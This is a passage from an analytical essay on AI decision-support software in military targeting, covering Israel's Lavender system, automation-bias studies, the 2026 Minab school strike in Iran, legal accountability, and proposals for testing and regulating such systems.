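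The most important question is whether anyone checked again who the man was. In B.'s account, the step after the voice check concerned how many other people the bomb would kill. A target room that receives a name, a phone number and an address can repeat the original mistake unless somebody re-examines the evidence behind them. The IDF's rules require an analyst to do that before the file moves on, but rules are weak evidence of what happened in the autumn of 2023. In *Gaza*, its account of Israel's digital tools, Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could not establish when and where the army used them. The IDF could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many of Lavender's suggestions its analysts and target rooms rejected each week.

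### Permissive rules or fast software

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, doubts that AI is to blame. In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), he said that if things were going wrong, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules", not because machines were malfunctioning. Sylvia likewise blames human choices alone for any failure to spare civilians.

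Much of the +972 reporting supports them, because people made the decisions it describes. Abraham's sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. They said it preferred to hit people at home, where they were easiest to find, and used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones.

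A simple calculation shows how much such rules matter. One officer gave the example of a house containing one militant and ten civilians. If an army bombs 1,000 such houses and every identification is correct, it kills 1,000 militants and 10,000 civilians. If 100 of the supposed militants are really civilians, it kills 900 militants and 10,100 civilians. The errors raise the civilian death toll by only 1 per cent, although the 1,100 people killed in those 100 houses include no militants.

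The timing is another reason not to blame Lavender for everything. The air force announced its 3,600 targets in the first days of the war, but Abraham's sources date the blanket approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks in. The army was therefore striking very fast before it handed identification to Lavender, though the Gospel and other tools may have contributed to the early bombing.

Dorsey answers that permissive rules need a supply of targets, as she had argued about drones. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the army reserved strikes on family homes for senior militants. The list held a few dozen names, and officers could investigate each one by hand. After 7 October the army extended the practice to every member of Hamas's military wing. It did not know who most of the junior members were, and it relied on software to name tens of thousands of them. The software thus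 helped determine how many strikes the army carried out under rules that set how many civilians could die in each one.

If the reporting is accurate, this is a convincing account of scale, but it is a weaker argument for concentrating on AI. Bo and Dorsey themselves write that very fast decisions threaten precautions whether or not an army uses AI. The Israeli army would probably have killed far fewer civilians if it had stopped bombing junior militants in their homes than if it had only given up Lavender.

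In a statement reported by the NZ Herald, the IDF said that the software tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". That may be true of some strikes, since better information can show that a building is full of people. Sylvia sees no reason to doubt that Israel's casualty estimates are accurate. But under a limit of 20 deaths, a strike accurately estimated to kill ten people can still go ahead.

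Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that writers on precautions, including Bo and Dorsey, have concentrated on the human operator. An army can also take precautions to protect civilians earlier, when it defines who counts as a target, chooses a method for finding targets and selects the features that method will use. For Lavender, that could have meant removing civil defence workers from the training data or refusing to lower the threshold when targets were scarce. Either step could have spared people whom no analyst would have recognised as civilians in 20 seconds.

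### What experiments show about reviewers

Experiments can help show whether people catch a machine's mistakes when they are free to do so, a part of Dorsey's case that does not depend on anonymous officers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national-security scenario. Participants gave an answer, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and that tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

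The participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The study also compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it does not prove that training would solve the problem. Still, it gives armies reason to worry about officers who feel they understand an AI system after a short course.

Professionals do better, but wrong advice misleads them too, even when they are experienced. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists assessed 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced group chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

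Dorsey also worries that people lose the skill they need to disagree with a machine. She cites *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without its help. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

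That is a large drop in a short time, and the 19 doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, so something else may also have changed. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, nearly doubled after AI was introduced, and tired doctors may have missed more. The result justifies testing targeting staff for loss of skill, but it cannot show how much they would lose.

Targeting staff have some advantages over these doctors and some disadvantages. They train to question intelligence, and they can ask colleagues or order another drone flight. But they also face an enemy who tries to deceive them, and superiors who may want quick approval. Doctors often learn from a later test whether they were right. According to Sylvia's summary, Abraham's sources said that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants, so an analyst who approved the wrong man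 might never have found out.

Armies could measure how review time affects analysts' ability to catch mistakes. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray feed and record how many the screeners catch. In exercises, an army could similarly add known civilians to a list of proposed targets and vary the time per name from 20 seconds to half an hour. If analysts rejected most of the planted names within a minute, Dorsey would have to soften her claim about speed. If they missed most of them even with half an hour per name, more time alone would not make their review meaningful.

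## Who answers for a wrong strike, and what should be regulated

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab while pupils were in class. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports 157 dead identified by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Other counts reach 175. Dorsey and Taylor Woodcock, a researcher at the Asser Institute, see the strike as an example of what happens when a military feeds old intelligence into fast software. The case is difficult for them, though, because the same mistake might have happened without AI.

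### The strike and the unpublished inquiry

The school stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes it as one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children whose families have close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Those ties did not make the pupils or the building lawful targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base in one compound, while images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school.

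Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* recounts that the investigative group Bellingcat identified a US Tomahawk missile from video and satellite images. Most public information about the cause comes from anonymous officials. They told the New York Times that officers at US Central Command had generated the coordinates from outdated data, according to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that officials thought AI was unlikely to be the cause. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings out of "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026).

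The Pentagon has not published a report confirming any of this. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that independent investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, and that the military then needed more time because the failures went back years. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would hold back the nearly finished report until after the November midterm elections. Newsweek reported on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased.

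### What commanders should have known

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that staff already knew the intelligence was stale, and that AI-assisted work moved it towards a strike faster than anyone checked it. They do not argue that AI mistook a school for a base. Their main source is a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who appeared in a Sky documentary. He said the agency's rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but many records went far longer without review. He also said analysts repeatedly warned their superiors, who considered the state of the records acceptable. Someone had reportedly questioned the school's classification years before the strike.

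The fence had stood for about ten years, so if the rule applied to this site, analysts should have reviewed its record about twice in that time, even at the slowest pace allowed. If nobody had ever fully developed the site as a target, it is hard to see why it was on a strike list.

The legal argument depends on what a commander knew or should have known. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the analysts' warnings should have alerted commanders to the risk, which made further checks part of their duty to verify. They add that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably "reckless disregard" rather than an accident. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had concluded in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

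The weak point is the step from what analysts knew to what commanders knew. An analyst may know that thousands of records are old, while the officer who approves a strike doesn't know that the record for that target is one of them. This gap matters less for the responsibility of the United States, since both people act for the same state, but it matters a great deal for the guilt of an individual officer. CNN reported that the warnings reached senior commanders, which would narrow the gap if correct.

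Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that even a clear breach of the law need not be a war crime. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks nobody should face criminal liability for a wartime act that was not wilful. Kumar (2026) argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that recklessness may be enough. In Crootof's view, the United States could be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no officer committed a crime. She proposes a way to compensate civilians harmed by accidents in war, because they now have no remedy under international or domestic law.

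Woodcock and Dorsey warn that routine haste could loosen the reasonable-commander standard, and their warning also applies to old records. If every headquarters kept up with its software by no longer checking its records against recent satellite images, a wrongly chosen target might look like an honest mistake. The revalidation rule offers some protection because it gives a court a standard that the US military set for itself, but the military could relax the rule.

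Minab offers less support for their claim that AI makes blame harder to trace. They accept that responsibility does not disappear, but argue that complex systems obscure who knew what. Yet one of CNN's sources said that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. Software can also make blame easier to trace by recording who approved a target and what the screen showed at the time. So far the main obstacle to accountability has been the Pentagon's refusal to publish what it knows. If the failures go back years, many people share the blame, but that would also be true if the military had used no AI.

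### Blame the Pentagon or the software

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) argues that the military's process for choosing targets failed. She compares the Minab strike with a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 US strike in the same country, which killed ten civilians. In both Afghanistan strikes, she writes, operators read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed.

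The Pentagon had begun to address such mistakes. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and later hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof says defence secretary Pete Hegseth scrapped this work. Shoker and Dorsey describe a severe cut, citing a Pentagon report that the staff of its civilian protection centre fell from about 40 to nine during 2025.

Crootof's view is closer to Dorsey's than her title suggests. She thinks bad data probably led to the school strike, and that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and more widely. But she would start by repairing the targeting process, whether or not it uses AI. On the present evidence, Crootof explains Minab better, because an old record, a fixed target and a hurried commander are enough to produce the strike without AI. Dorsey's explanation would be much stronger if the inquiry found that software had put the school on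 the target list or hidden the age of its record.

US officials have confirmed that the military used AI in the Iran operation to process intelligence and help analysts identify potential targets, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). That does not show what AI did in the Minab strike. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Palantir has an interest in denying fault, but nothing public contradicts its statement. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

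The figures for the wider campaign are also uncertain. Woodcock and Dorsey write that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds. Völkerrechtsblog gives nearly 2,000 for the same period, or one about every three minutes. The two sources may have counted different things.

Dorsey's texts also give three different accounts of a figure of 1,000 targets. She and Luke Moffett present it as an hourly rate that Central Command said it had reached, she and Woodcock as an hourly rate the Pentagon hopes to reach, and she and Sarah Shoker as a daily rate in Iran. The hourly rate is 24 times the daily one, so the figure is weak evidence without the Pentagon's original wording. Woodcock and Dorsey's statement that xAI's model Grok generated 2,000 of the first 5,000 targets is also weak evidence, because they attribute it to unspecified reports. Even if it is accurate,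 analysts might have chosen the same targets without Grok.

In Klonick, Feldstein and Patja's *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (2026), Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, accepts that US forces hit many targets but says there is still too much "fog of war" to know whether they were the right ones.

### Where states should discuss decision support

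States have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, mainly in a group of governmental experts that meets in Geneva under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. Dorsey complains that these talks overlook the software armies already use to choose targets. Bo and Dorsey think decision support escaped attention because a human stays in the process, which makes the software look like mere assistance.

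They still advise against adding it to the Geneva group's work, because a wider agenda could slow progress on autonomous weapons. They would instead take it to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and could lead the drafting of rules. They also recommend the intergovernmental summits on responsible military AI, the next of which was due in South Korea in September 2024.

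Blanchard and Bruun give further reasons for keeping decision support separate from autonomous weapons. The Geneva group has mostly avoided tying its work to any particular technology, so it might neglect problems specific to AI. Decision support is also used for far more than attacks, including supply planning and conflict forecasting. But a separate process would need time, money and new expertise, and its rules might contradict those for autonomous weapons.

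That last risk is serious, because the same system can count as an autonomous weapon or as decision support depending on whether an operator must confirm each attack. Strict rules for autonomous weapons and loose ones for decision support would give armies a reason to add a confirmation step that operators approve without checking. Bo and Dorsey's plan therefore needs some link between the two sets of talks.

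Blanchard and Bruun also consider leaving decision support to general rules on military AI. This would be flexible, but general rules would probably not cover the particular risks of decision support in much detail. They think the evidence could justify any of the three approaches, and recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process. They are hardly opponents of Dorsey, since they thank both her and Bo in their acknowledgements.

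Existing law applies to an attack planned with AI. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them. It is less clear whether this requirement covers decision-support software. The International Committee of the Red Cross says it should when the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how weapons are used.

Assaad and Dorsey agree that such reviews are needed but doubt that one review is enough. They concede that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems could in principle have passed, since the problems came mostly from how the army used them. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later used it for targeting, so approval for the original purpose would have given little assurance about the new one. Assaad and Dorsey want states to repeat the review when the software or its use changes.

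### Compared with which human?

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller has challenged an assumption behind many calls for human control. In *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls his emotions. Real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired. Heller was writing about autonomous weapons, but his objection also applies to decision support. At Minab, people reportedly let the records decay and ignored the warnings.

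Woodcock and Dorsey answer this kind of argument without naming Heller. They say that humans and AI produce the result together, so it is a mistake to ask whether AI outperforms error-prone humans. An analyst who would have questioned a colleague's rough note may accept the same claim on a polished screen. They also defend "friction", the delays that give people time to doubt and check, against the view that it is just inefficiency.

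Woodcock and Dorsey are right that an army should judge analysts and AI together. But this does not answer Heller's objection, because he can still ask whether the same analysts make more mistakes with AI than without it, and Woodcock and Dorsey do not have figures for that comparison. Friction also helps only when someone uses the time to check. Ten more minutes with the Minab record would have saved nobody if the officer had spent them waiting for a signature. Software that compared the record with recent images might have found the fence.

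### Red lines and the burden of proof

Shoker and Dorsey's article of August 2026 begins with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Shoker and Dorsey think company "red lines" of this kind set a very low bar. As long as a person approved each strike, a model could help choose thousands of targets without breaking a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the company would still look responsible.

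Crootof sees more value in Anthropic's position. Military contractors have a strong incentive to oversell their products, so she takes it seriously when one says publicly that its technology is too unreliable for a particular use. But she agrees that companies cannot be the main safeguard, and later events support them both on that point. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November. If a company can face this for setting even modest limits, few others are likely to set stricter ones.

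Shoker and Dorsey would require a state to show, before it uses decision support in targeting, that the system can be used lawfully. Companies would have to supply the information needed to judge this. The tests would cover the model together with its data and interface, the staff, the chain of command and the pace of work, because a model that does well on a written test may still mislead a tired officer with hundreds of targets to review.

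One Pentagon claim shows why the whole arrangement matters. The department says an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that a faster check is not necessarily a better one. The army could use the saved time to check more buildings or to strike sooner, and testing the software alone would not show which.

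### Could an army prove it?

No army could meet a standard of proof that required certainty. Assaad and Dorsey acknowledge that simulations cannot fully reproduce battle, and no test can show in advance whether every future strike will be proportionate. Requiring certainty would amount to a ban, which Dorsey does not seek.

Exercises with planted civilian targets could supply a narrower form of proof. Suppose an army wants to show that its analysts and software together approve strikes on no more than one in 1,000 of the civilian sites they examine. If they review 3,000 such sites in an exercise and approve none, the army can be about 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit under those conditions. At ten minutes per site, the exercise would take 500 working hours. A military that can strike 13,000 targets in 38 days could easily spare that time. Running the same exercise without AI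 would also answer Heller's question.

The result would not apply to every war. Feldstein says that Maven models succeeded 70 per cent of the time in places like Afghanistan but less than 30 per cent of the time in the forests of the Philippines. Enemies also adapt. Crootof describes a test in which eight US Marines fooled a system trained to detect them, some by somersaulting and one by posing as a fir tree. An army would have to repeat at least part of its tests for new terrain, a new model or a faster pace, and stay within the limits it had tested.

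Shoker and Dorsey do not say what error rate would be acceptable or who could stop a deployment. They want independent oversight, but armies guard their targeting data, and a government that withholds a finished report on a school strike is unlikely to let outsiders veto its software. Getting governments to accept oversight is harder than working out an acceptable error rate. Allies could still require test results before sharing intelligence, and parliaments could require them before approving the system's purchase.

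The tests would also have to include bad records, because an exercise with clean, current data would have missed the danger at Minab. Assaad and Dorsey want developers to build in explainability and audit records from the start. A simple feature based on that idea could block any fixed target whose record is more than five years old until a named officer confirms that someone has checked a recent image. A commander could still override the block, but investigators would know who had done it.
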